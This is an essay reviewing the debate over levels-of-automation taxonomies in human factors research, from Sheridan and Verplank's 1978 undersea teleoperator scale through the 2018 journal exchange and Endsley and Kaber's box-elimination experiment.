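# The debate over levels-of-automation taxonomies in human factors research

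## Sheridan's scale, its successors and the 2018 exchange

Levels of automation are ordered scales that describe how a task is divided between a person and a machine, from the person doing all of it by hand to the machine doing all of it alone. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment to suit them, have drawn up such scales since 1978, first for undersea robots and later for cockpits, control rooms and cars. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* (Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen, 2016) covers many of these scales.

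Critics argue that the scales mislead designers of automated systems. Defenders, several of whom built the scales, admit the scales have faults but want to keep them for research and early design. Researchers have recently extended the debate to AI agents, which use language models to plan and take actions over several steps, by proposing similar levels for them.

### Function allocation and the Fitts list

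All these scales help designers with function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. Designers often make that decision by default. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, engineers who designed their own scale, write in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) that designers usually automate whatever the computer can do and leave the operator with fragmented tasks that are hard to train anyone for.

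In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, writing about air traffic control, drew up a famous list of what people and machines each do better. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine operations, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

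A designer who follows the list assigns each function entirely to the party whose column it falls under. The method also depends on data, because a general remark about human judgement does not show how well an operator will judge a particular display. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning recall in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that Fitts's group saw the comparison would need a research programme on human performance. Jamieson and Skraaning trace the idea of levels back to 1951, though the more usual starting point is a table from 1978.

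### The 1978 scale

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published that table in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on undersea vehicles and especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance. Divers were then working near their depth limits, and nobody could build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the sea floor unaided. Computers were quickly getting smaller and cheaper, so the sensible course for the time being was to add modest computing to the remote arm and leave the planning to a person. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The machine senses and acts by itself for short stretches under restricted conditions, while a person watches it and occasionally steps in or reprograms it. Because control can pass back and forth, the terms "manual" and "automatic" are not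 enough to describe such systems.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels and applies to a single elementary decision rather than a whole job. For example, an operator on a ship might have to decide where a robot arm should grip a lost instrument to recover it from the sea floor.

| Level | Who does what | The lost instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the chosen action to the computer to carry out | The operator studies the video, settles on the handle and orders the grip |
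| 2 | The computer works out the options | The computer marks every place the claw could hold, and the operator picks one |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore | The computer marks the places and recommends the handle |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it | The computer settles on the handle; the operator gives the order or doesn't |
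| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The claw closes on the handle once the operator presses "yes" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The computer announces the grip, waits ten seconds and closes the claw unless the operator objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and has to report it afterwards | The claw closes, and a message tells the operator so |
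| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The operator finds out by asking |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides to | The operator finds out if the program rates the news worth sending |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The program judges whether the instrument is worth recovering, and the operator may never hear |

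The steps on Sheridan's scale differ in kind. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the work of finding and choosing options. Between levels 5 and 6, the operator goes from approving each action to only being able to veto it. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts in the same way, and only its reporting to the operator changes. Moving up one level can therefore change the operator's work a lot or hardly at all.

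The original table also had a column of human functions and a column of computer functions beside each of its ten descriptions. The functions were described with a few verbs, which Kaber and Endsley give as "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells", and arrows joined the columns. At level 5, the computer gets the options and selects one, an arrow leads to the person, who approves, and another leads back to the computer, which starts the action. The table therefore showed in outline what each party had to pass to the other and when one of them had to wait.

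The list that circulates now is shorter. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) printed ten one-line descriptions without columns or arrows. Gawron (2019) reprints this version in *Automation in Aviation*, a survey of older research for the MITRE Corporation. The computer is the grammatical subject of nearly every line, where it suggests, executes or informs. The person approves, vetoes or asks, and readers must work out for themselves what that person would need to see and do to approve sensibly.

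The short list also changed what some levels describe. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 3, it narrows the options to a few, whereas Sheridan and Verplank had it recommend one. At level 10, it ignores the human, though in 1978 it might still have told him something. Several critics complain that levels leave out how people and machines work together, and this complaint fits the short list better than it fits the 1978 table it came from.

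### Four stages

The ten levels describe deciding and acting, but operators also spend much of their time looking at things and working out what they mean. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguished four kinds of work that a machine can take over, the stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets a profile of four settings instead of the single rank the older scale gave it.

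On the undersea job, a camera that follows the instrument by itself automates information acquisition, and a program that estimates whether the handle will bear the weight automates analysis. No single number on the 1978 scale describes a design that automates both heavily, leaves the choice of grip to the operator, and then lets the computer drive the claw.

The three men offered the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. A designer considering a type and level of automation first asks how it would affect the performance of the people involved, then turns to secondary questions, such as how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. They also warned that automation changes human work and does not simply replace it, and that it can burden operators with new coordination. Critics later used much the same point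 to argue against levels.

Christopher Wickens, the third author, later combined stages and levels in one measure, the degree of automation. It rises when a machine works at a higher level in any stage or takes over a later stage. The measure restores the single ordering that the four-stage profile lacks, which makes it easier to compare experiments on very different machines.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

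Much of the interest in the middle of these scales comes from concern about what happens to operators near the top. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that it was meant to remove. Designers typically leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so someone who has only monitored the machine during normal operation must take over when something goes wrong. Operators tend to respond slowly or poorly in this situation, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

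Kaber and Endsley list four factors that contribute to the problem: operators who monitor for long periods miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the system's state, and lose manual skills through lack of practice. One of their examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in 1985, which they misidentify as an Air China flight in 1989. An engine lost power, the autopilot compensated, and the crew did not grasp how much correction the aircraft needed. When the correction stopped, the jet fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. It's a good example because the autopilot compensated well for some time, which hid the evidence the pilots needed.

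Those pilots lacked situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. Endsley (1995) called these three parts perception, comprehension and projection, and numbered them levels 1 to 3, which are unrelated to levels of automation. To measure situation awareness, experimenters freeze a simulation, hide the displays and ask the operator questions. Kaber (2000) describes a version for airline pilots in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a report to NASA. It had about 45 questions, 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection, and the experimenters compared the answers with the recorded state of the simulated aircraft. The method tests what a pilot knows at that moment, not how confident the pilot feels.

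If the problems come from taking people out of the work, a scale that shows where they could stay involved might help a designer. Endsley and a colleague, Esin Kiris, had tried a short scale in 1995. Gawron summarises its five levels: no automation; advice from the computer; a computer that decides and acts with the person's agreement; a computer that the person can only veto; and full automation. This is close to a shortened version of the 1978 scale. Both focus on who makes the final decision.

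### The ten levels of 1999

Endsley and Kaber published a different kind of taxonomy in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), along with an experiment on thirty subjects. They wanted it to apply to piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and teleoperation. In all of these, operators pursue several goals at once and many tasks compete for their attention under time pressure. They divided such work into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each level assigns each function to the person, the computer or both.

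| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
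| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This taxonomy is much more explicit about the person's remaining tasks than the short list of 2000. At level 7, for example, the operator helps to watch the displays and chooses from options that the computer alone generates. Levels 9 and 10 differ only in whether a person is still watching.

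The functions only partly match the four stages. Endsley and Kaber split deciding into generating options and selecting one. Parasuraman and colleagues have one stage for choosing an action, but they separate acquiring information from analysing it.

The computer's role does not grow steadily from one level to the next, though. The computer alone handles implementing at level 3, but shares it with the person at level 4. Selecting is shared at level 6 and returns to the person at level 7, while generating is done by the computer alone at level 7 and shared at level 8. The order of the ten levels therefore depends partly on a judgement about which functions matter most, and someone who weighted the functions differently could defend a different order. This matters for any claim that people do better or worse "as the level rises".

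For a study of pilots, Kaber matched five of the levels to the automatic flight systems of the MD-11 airliner. Batch processing resembled the modes that control speed, heading and altitude. Shared control resembled switching between the flight computer's keypad and the control panel to set the flight parameters, and decision support resembled programming a flight plan through the keypad. Supervisory control corresponded to fully automated flight in which the pilot could still step in and reprogram the plan, and full automation corresponded to completely automatic control of the aircraft. The fit is loose because the cockpit equipment came as a set of modes that pilots combine, and Kaber had to decide which level each combination "resembles".

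### The 2018 exchange

In March 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the state of such models. It contained a short editorial, the *Preface to the Special Issue on Advancing Models of Human–Automation Interaction* (2018), a target article by Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, and replies to it. Kaber reviewed the conceptual criticisms of levels. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports three of them: that some levels should not be used at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they address the wrong design question. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep the scales and add detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. He illustrated this with the driving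 levels of SAE, the automotive engineers' standards body.

The most convenient summaries of several of the replies are Kaber's own, in the slides of a 2019 talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. They call for some caution because he is the person under discussion, and each is a few lines long.

Wickens stayed closest to the existing scales. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), published online ahead of the issue, he retold the origins of stages and levels and argued that his trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in places and elaborated it in others. The trade-off is that more automation helps in routine work but hurts more when the automation fails. It is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Endsley also found levels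 useful, but as one variable among many. She offered a broader model of how people oversee autonomous systems, which includes the interface and the style of interaction. Catherine Burns, in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agreed with Kaber's article and thought the larger problem was that human factors could not keep pace with technology. She called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and more observation in the field.

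A larger group wanted to start from something other than the division of tasks. Christopher Miller agreed that dividing a complicated interaction into discrete levels can reveal some causes and effects, but objected that it omits details a designer needs, such as how people and machines negotiate who will do what. Neelam Naikar objected that levels record who does a task, when the useful information is who could do it, and that they ignore change over time. Missy Cummings thought the scales were good for classifying systems and little else. She preferred to start with the kinds of expertise a task demands and how uncertain the conditions are. Alex Kirlik wanted designers to study the shortcuts and adaptations that operators actually use. Judging by the passage that EE World Online quotes, Evan Byrne's reply was milder, saying that better knowledge of human behaviour would strengthen the models.

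Two replies in this group focused on joint work. Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed designing around interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on one another when they work together. John Lee suggested analysing networks of people, machines and surroundings, arguing that automation is never a single independent element. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a later paper on driving, takes from Lee a contrast between asking "who does what" and asking "how to work together". That contrast fairly describes the difference between this group and the scale-builders.

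Jamieson and Skraaning went furthest, writing that the field should at least consider abandoning levels, even without a replacement. They agreed with much of Kaber's reading of the evidence but drew the opposite conclusion. After so many years of unreliable predictions, they suspected that the concepts were faulty and doubted that finer scales or more data would fix them.

Sheridan also replied, forty years after his table. He doubted that anyone could make a science of function allocation for system design, and he expected the design of large systems that combine people and automation to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

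## The case that the scales mislead designers

Sheridan's doubts about a science of function allocation do not rule out using his scale as a rough aid, but many critics think even this does harm. They argue that a designer who starts from a scale asks how much the machine should do and overlooks what determines whether the system will work. This complaint combines several independent objections. Some apply mainly to the ten one-line descriptions that most people know, while others apply to any scheme that divides work into human and machine shares. The four-stage model already addresses part of the complaint.

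### Automation changes the work that remains

Fitts's list assumes that a designer can give one of a person's tasks to a machine without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that methods based on this kind of substitution cannot help people and machines coordinate. They wrote that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Substitution methods treat these effects as quantities, with more work for one party and less for the other. Dekker and Woods saw no point in refining the lists and wanted designers to work out instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

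With the robot arm on the sea floor, at level 4 the computer chooses a grip and the operator orders it. At level 6 the claw closes after ten seconds unless the operator objects. On paper the operator has lost one small task, giving the order, but they have also gained a new one. They must judge the computer's choice within ten seconds, possibly after an hour in which every choice was fine. Spotting a bad grip that a program proposes takes a different skill from choosing a good one, and it needs a different display. Bainbridge described the same problem on a larger scale in industrial plants.

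The same assumption appears in arguments about safety. In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) engineer giving his own views, disputes the familiar argument that because human error contributes to 80% of aviation accidents, replacing people with automation would remove most of the errors. He answers that the errors shift, often to places where they have worse consequences, and that automation introduces failures of its own. The 80% figure also leaves out the accidents that people prevented by adapting to unusual situations, which nobody counts.

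This objection applies less to levels of automation than to Fitts's list, because levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale include approving and vetoing, jobs that exist only when there is a machine to supervise. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 taxonomy is more detailed, but in some ways the objection applies to it more than to the 1978 scale. It uses the same four functions at every level, so "monitoring" covers both a pilot's glance at the instruments while flying by hand and a long watch over an aircraft that flies itself.

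The four-stage model is harder to criticize on these grounds, because Parasuraman and colleagues accepted in 2000 that automation changes people's work, and they put its effect on people first. A designer who followed them conscientiously would look for the changes Dekker and Woods described. But the model has no terms for describing those changes, so the designer has to find out some other way what kind of job is left.

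### One rank for many functions

Christopher Miller criticized dividing interaction into levels well before the 2018 exchange. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force, Miller (2005) called a levels framework "simply a convenient parsing" of the very many ways people and automation can interact. He then used the example of an assistant who books travel to distinguish three meanings of "more automation".

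An assistant who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" works at a higher level of abstraction than one who must be told which website to use, whether to fly non-stop and whether to book a car. An assistant who hands over the tickets has more authority than one who must get approval for each decision. An assistant who can spend $5,000 of the company's credit without asking controls more resources than one who must ask above $100, a dimension Miller called aggregation.

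Miller granted that the three dimensions are not entirely independent, but they can easily vary separately. Suppose one assistant plans whole trips and needs approval for every booking, while another books without asking but only the exact flight requested. Neither is more automated than the other until someone decides how to weigh abstraction against authority. In Miller's reading, Sheridan's scale ranks authority and has little to do with what the machine is working on.

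Authority can also differ between the parts of one job. Miller described a mission in which a drone flies over and photographs a target, and he gave each task a different degree of authority. The last column below roughly matches his categories to the 1978 scale.

| Task | What the drone's automation may do | Nearest 1978 level |
|---|---|---|
| Get airborne | Submit a plan and carry it out once a person approves | 5 |
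| Fly to the target | Decide and act with no need to ask or report | 8 or higher |
| Photograph the target | Recommend a course of action, leaving the decision to a person | 3 or 4 |
| "Destage", the closing task | Decide and act, then report | 7 |

Calling this drone "level 6", as a sort of average, would describe none of the four tasks.

The four-stage model partly addresses this. A designer could draw up a separate profile for each of the drone's tasks, which would give sixteen settings. Miller regarded the stages as a coarse grouping of tasks and wanted a finer one. He suggested reporting that the automation decides where to point the sensors and informs the operator, rather than that the automation of information acquisition is "high". He did not object to ordered scales as such. His own scheme ranks authority in seven categories, from none to full, and applies them separately to each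 task and each resource.

A single level can hide many differences in how work is divided between person and machine. Kaliardos counted the possible divisions for the SAE driving levels. There are three main functions: controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode for when something fails, which makes six. Each of those can also involve checking whether conditions such as weather suit it, which makes twelve, and separating decisions from actions makes twenty-four. If either the driver or the car could do each of the twenty-four, there would be 2²⁴ possible arrangements, or almost 17 million. Nearly all would be useless, but SAE has only six levels. Level 1 covers automated speed or steering and level 2 covers both together, and Kaliardos could find no clear reason for these particular selections beyond a general progression towards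 more automation.

Kaliardos doesn't object to using levels of automation only for description, but he worries about using them in rules. In 2022 an advisory committee on drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight recommended categories to the FAA that appear to tie pilot qualifications and equipment to a level of automation for the whole aircraft. Such a rule could look orderly but require the wrong training for some crews, because safe operation depends on the particular functions and how the crew works with them.

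Dividing a continuum into steps causes a separate problem, which Miller pressed in 2018, by Kaber's account. At level 6, for example, the operator can only veto the computer's plan. With ten minutes' warning, the operator can study the plan almost as carefully as if the computer had asked for approval, but with half a second, the operator can do nothing and is effectively at level 7. Both designs have the same rank, yet they differ more for the operator than some neighbouring levels do. Miller had noted in 2005 that when a person has only a veto, nobody can guarantee that they will manage to intervene in time.

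Adding categories at the boundaries doesn't obviously help, and having fewer makes things worse. The FAA has described the future of air taxis using three categories: a human always in direct control, a human who supervises and can take over, and a human who helps when the automation requests it. Kaliardos points out that the second could cover almost anything, including the way many aircraft fly now. Alerts, which signal that pilots need to act, seem to belong in all three.

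Any scale with steps has this problem. The four-stage model formally avoids it because each stage is a continuum, although an experimenter still has to pick a few settings to test. Jamieson and Skraaning report that plants in the process industries combine protections, controllers, scripts and programs so thoroughly that assigning a configuration to a level is guesswork. Researchers could respond with several hierarchies, one for each stage or system function, and let the settings change with circumstances. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that researchers would then risk describing unique situations without making general predictions that a designer could use.

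A single rank can support a general claim such as "people lose track of the system as the level rises", but it describes most real systems badly. A detailed profile describes them well but supports hardly any general claims. Wickens's degree of automation returns to a single ordering, so it is open to the same objection that it flattens a system's profile into one rank.

### Coordination and change over time

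Two systems can both be at level 5 and require different things of the operator. One displays "Grip the handle?" and a button. The other shows the camera view, the estimated load on the handle and the next best place to hold. In both, the computer selects and the person approves, but only the second gives the operator grounds for approving. Several of the 2018 replies start from differences like this that the levels don't capture, including Matthew Johnson and colleagues' argument for designing around interdependence. Miller, as Kaber summarises him, wanted designers to consider whether the person and the machine share an understanding of the task that would let them negotiate who does what.

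Neelam Naikar's distinction between who does a task and who could do it matters most when conditions change. Suppose a program is using video to find a handle underwater, and silt clouds the water until it no longer can. The job can continue if the operator is able to locate the handle by sonar, but it stops if only the program could ever have found it. The level of automation is the same in both cases because it describes who does the task in clear water. Naikar wanted designers to map the limits of each party's abilities and use the overlap, so that work can move between them.

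Thinking in levels also confines attention to a single human-automation unit, as *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* explains, following John Lee. In driving, that unit is the driver and the car's own systems. Kaber took up Lee's point in his slides, observing that another automated vehicle might supply a car with information or compete with it for a lane. The car's own level of automation doesn't describe either interaction.

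The short list of 2000 is the most open to this objection because it dropped the arrows of the 1978 table, which would have alerted a designer to a missing message. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy marks functions as shared by putting "both" in fifteen of the forty cells in its table, but it doesn't indicate who leads or what happens when the two disagree. The four-stage model doesn't answer the objection either, because it gives a designer more places to record the machine's share of the work but no place to record how the human and machine coordinate.

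Defenders of the scales have a better reply to the criticism that they ignore change over time. A system can move between levels during operation, depending on events or the operator's condition, and researchers were already studying such adaptive automation in the 1990s. This reply accounts for changes in who does what, but not for how operators learn that their tasks have just changed or whether they are ready for the change.

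Every model leaves things out, and a scale that omits the interface seems to do no harm as long as designers remember to design one. The critics therefore need evidence that designers who use scales neglect what the scales omit. The closest they have is a report from the Pentagon's advisers.

### The Defense Science Board's verdict

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy funded by the Department of Defense. It found the studies not particularly helpful for design and called them "counter-productive", because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It recommended that the department abandon levels altogether.

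The task force wanted more automation and thought the armed services were making too little use of proven techniques such as automatic take-off and landing. But it considered levels a poor way to achieve this. They wrongly implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades and that designers could build a class of vehicles to operate at one grade for a whole mission. A system performs many functions at once, some under close human control and some not, so it can be at several levels at the same time. Program managers had nonetheless used levels as a roadmap for development. According to the task force, this led to designs that provided particular functions but lacked resilience as a whole.

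The report also describes the effects of poor design. Forces had needed additional staff to work around the limitations of their unmanned systems, and new kinds of failure had contributed to deaths from friendly fire. These facts fit what Dekker and Woods said about substitution, since machines meant to relieve people had created work for them. But the task force attributed the problems to several causes, including the rush to get equipment into combat, and blaming them on a taxonomy would be a stretch. The verdict on levels is the considered judgement of an expert panel, and nobody compared programs that had used levels with programs that hadn't.

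The framework that the Defense Science Board task force proposed instead dropped the ranking but kept function allocation, which Dekker and Woods had said could bring no progress on coordination. Its first requirement is an explicit allocation of cognitive functions between human and computer. It also has designers look at a system from three angles: the needs of people at different ranks, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; the phases of the mission; and the trade-offs in the design, such as more precise results in familiar situations but more brittleness in new ones. The task force even described autonomy as a continuum, running from complete human control of all decisions to broad delegation with light supervision.

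The report strongly supports the critics who object to a single rank and to the neglect of the human side, but it doesn't support those who want to stop asking who does what. Some of its criticism doesn't apply to Sheridan and Verplank, who ranked arrangements for making a decision, not a machine's intelligence. The complaint that a system can be at several levels at once does apply to their scale when someone uses it to rate an entire vehicle. The four-stage model had already allowed for a system to be at several levels twelve years before the report.

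### Design questions outside the scales

A scale can also narrow the range of designs people consider. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that research on levels implies one answer to the question of how automation should interact with people, which is to adjust the level and then monitor task performance, situation awareness and workload. They ran into the limits of this approach when Jamieson and others were working out how crews might run highly automated nuclear plants. The team had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents, each looking after a component or subsystem, or with a single agent that represents them all. They also had to consider whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle the exchanges with the machines, and whether everyone should be able to follow those exchanges.

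They found no useful guidance on any of this in the research on levels, and an example shows why. Twenty controllers that each propose an action and wait for approval are at level 5, and so is a single coordinating program that proposes a combined plan and waits for approval. In the first design, the operators face a stream of small requests and must work out whether their answers fit together. In the second, they get one large request and may struggle to see what it contains. A crew could reasonably prefer either design, but the level can't help them choose because it is the same for both.

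This objection applies to every scale in the debate, including the four-stage model, which can give one agent and twenty agents identical profiles. A defender may fairly answer that Sheridan and Verplank never meant to advise designers on how many agents to build. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint is really about a research tradition that kept returning to the same variable. They warned that focusing on teamwork or trust alone would restrict designers in the same way.

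Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the scales hide an even larger set of designs. A line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, admits that one of his textbooks printed such a line. He now treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and asks designers to aim for high levels of both when the task is complex and poorly understood. One of his examples is the surgical robot, whose automation lets surgeons cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach, so the surgeon's control increases along with the automation. He still accepts high automation with little human control in devices such as airbags and pacemakers, where no one has time to intervene.

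Shneiderman's objection works well against people who rank entire systems on Sheridan's scale, but much less well against the scale as it was originally defined. The 1978 table covers only one elementary decision, and at that level control really is a trade-off. If the computer chooses the grip and closes the claw without asking, the operator has not chosen it. For a whole system the trade-off disappears, because a person can hand over the small decisions and gain more control over the large ones. Miller's traveller gives up the choice of booking website and still decides where to be on Monday.

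Shneiderman goes too far in criticizing the four-stage model. He argues that its stages refine the levels but keep the underlying message that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues gave no such advice, and Sheridan and Verplank had recommended leaving the planning to a person. Still, a scale numbered from one to ten encourages people to aim for the higher levels, whatever its makers intended. Shneiderman quotes a remark from 2000 in which Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

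### Faulty concepts or missing data

The most sweeping objection is that if researchers have worked on function allocation for decades and still cannot predict how people will perform, they may be using the wrong concepts. Jordan made this argument in 1963, fifteen years before Sheridan's scale. He wrote that when a science reaches a dead end despite diligent work, one should suspect "faulty concepts" before a shortage of facts, and he thought function allocation was such a case. Jamieson and Skraaning later applied his argument to levels of automation. They saw no systematic flaw in how researchers had run the experiments, so they suspected the concepts.

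Jamieson and Skraaning also quote Price, who reviewed function allocation methods in 1985. These methods assumed that designers would have large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," Price wrote. They think he has turned out to be right, and they don't expect the field ever to have the resources to collect the data. On this view, Kaber's plan for more detailed levels would make the problem worse, because each extra distinction would require more experiments.

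Jordan's and Price's arguments are hard to reconcile, however. If Price is right, levels might be sound but too expensive to use, and a cheap way to test thousands of operators could make them practical, whereas those tests would be wasted if Jordan is right. Jamieson and Skraaning also draw on Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. They consider such systems essentially unpredictable, so they prefer to build up knowledge from prototypes and realistic experiments. But if nobody can predict how a crew and a complex plant will behave, the failure of levels to do so doesn't count against levels in particular, because any other theory of who should do what would also fail.

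Jamieson and Skraaning count 65 years of poor predictions by starting from Fitts's list, which favours their argument. Jordan was criticising function allocation before anyone had published a ten-level scale, and the four-stage model was only eighteen years old when Jamieson and Skraaning wrote. However, their criticism applies to every model that rests on the same account of how people process information, including the four-stage model. If that account is flawed, refining the later models won't fix them.

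Some of the critics' other arguments make Jordan's diagnosis less compelling. One would expect inconsistent results if the level matters but so do the interface, the training and the surrounding team, because experimenters vary all of them from study to study. Endsley holds roughly this position when she treats the level as one variable among many. Critics who complain that a level leaves out the interface have given her a way to explain the weak predictions without abandoning the concept.

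## The case for keeping the scales

Kaber's 2018 target article defends levels of automation but begins by granting many of their faults. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that results conflict and that models of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He thought that teamwork, trust and other factors also affect how well people work with automation. He wanted researchers to spend less time on artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face. Jamieson and Skraaning are Kaber's opponents, so some of the emphasis in their paraphrase may be theirs, but they quote him at several important points.

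### Kaber's reasons and his remedy

Even so, Kaber was reluctant to give up the scales before a replacement was ready. He called them "handy" and thought they were the best human factors researchers could offer designers. He also thought modelling with levels was still in its infancy, and he pointed to SAE's adoption of levels for driving as a sign that practitioners find them useful.

Some of the criticisms that EE World Online reports from his article are more damaging than others. Levels do not identify who is responsible for an outcome, but a defender of the scales can accept that and settle responsibility separately. The objection that some levels should never be used does little to weaken the scales, because a designer needs a name for an arrangement in order to rule it out. The complaint that levels address the wrong design question is more serious, because more detailed answers to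 "who does what" won't help if that is the wrong thing to ask.

Kaber also wrote, in a sentence that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, that if nobody can connect observed performance to the theoretical descriptions of levels, those descriptions "have little import in terms of systems design". By his own reading of the evidence, researchers had not clearly made that connection for the existing scales, so his defence depends largely on work they had not yet done.

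Kaber's 2019 slides give more detail about the descriptions he wanted to add to each level. On the 1978 scale, level 6 means that the computer will act unless the operator objects. A descriptive entry would add people's expected performance, workload and situation awareness at that level, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Designers would project these from data on older systems or from benchmark tests, then correct the projections with performance data from the new system once it was running.

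A table like this would be useful but very large. Ten levels, three measures and two conditions make sixty entries, and those would cover only one kind of work with one interface. This supports Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about the cost. Operating records would cost less than experiments, which is a point in Kaber's favour. But companies seldom run the same system at several levels with comparable crews, so the records would often leave it unclear whether the level or something else caused a difference in results.

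Kaber answered his commentators in an eight-page piece in the same volume. Exaly's *David B Kaber publications by year* lists six citations for the reply and 92 for the target article. In 2019 he still recommended his descriptive levels for detailed design, but he recommended the original scales for the concept phase of a project.

### The 1999 experiment

The research that Kaber wants to extend includes his own early work with Endsley. Earlier studies had mostly treated automation as all or nothing, with either the person or the machine doing the task. In their 1999 experiment, Endsley and Kaber used the ten levels of their taxonomy as experimental conditions, which let them study the effects of intermediate levels of automation.

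Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen, and had to select and eliminate each box before it got there. Each elimination earned a reward, a half-finished one earned nothing, and each box that reached the deadline brought a penalty. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy for choosing among them.

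The students worked in four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed at three random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times to test situation awareness. The table combines the results in the 1997 paper with the workload result from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

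| Measure | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | Levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped to carry out actions but not to plan them | Level 1, and levels where the computer also helped with strategy |
| Boxes missed | Fewest at levels 7 and 8 | Most at level 1 |
| Recovery after a failure | Levels where the student still took part in carrying out actions | Levels 3 and 8, where students queued boxes in advance |
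| Understanding of priorities and progress | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the student did not have to select the strategy alone | The other levels |
| Workload | Lower where the computer took over selecting | Higher where the student selected |

No level did best on everything. A designer who wanted the most work done would choose level 2 or 3, while one who wanted the fewest tasks overlooked would choose 7 or 8. Level 3, batch processing, was among the best for output in normal operation and among the worst for recovery after the computer failed. Kaber and Endsley thought that students who had queued boxes in advance were concentrating on future tasks and overlooked what was happening at the time, including the computer's failure.

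These results support the breakdown into functions much better than they support the ranking. Levels 3 and 8 are five steps apart, but students recovered badly at both because both levels include advance queueing. A designer who knew only the level numbers would have had no reason to expect the same weakness in both systems.

The findings on situation awareness don't fit the original case for intermediate levels either. Researchers hoped that keeping people involved would help them follow what was going on. In this task, students understood the situation better when the computer did or shared the selecting, even at full automation, where they had no function left. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload, saying that students who had to plan, select and monitor had less time to take in the boxes. The differences were significant for questions about comprehension but not for those about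 perception or projection. Still, they conflict with the simple rule that less involvement means less awareness.

According to the 1999 paper, students did significantly worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either did it alone. However, they missed the fewest boxes at level 7, where the computer generated the options, and level 8, where the two shared that job. Kaber and Endsley concluded in 1997 that intermediate levels improve performance, which is true of some intermediate levels on some measures.

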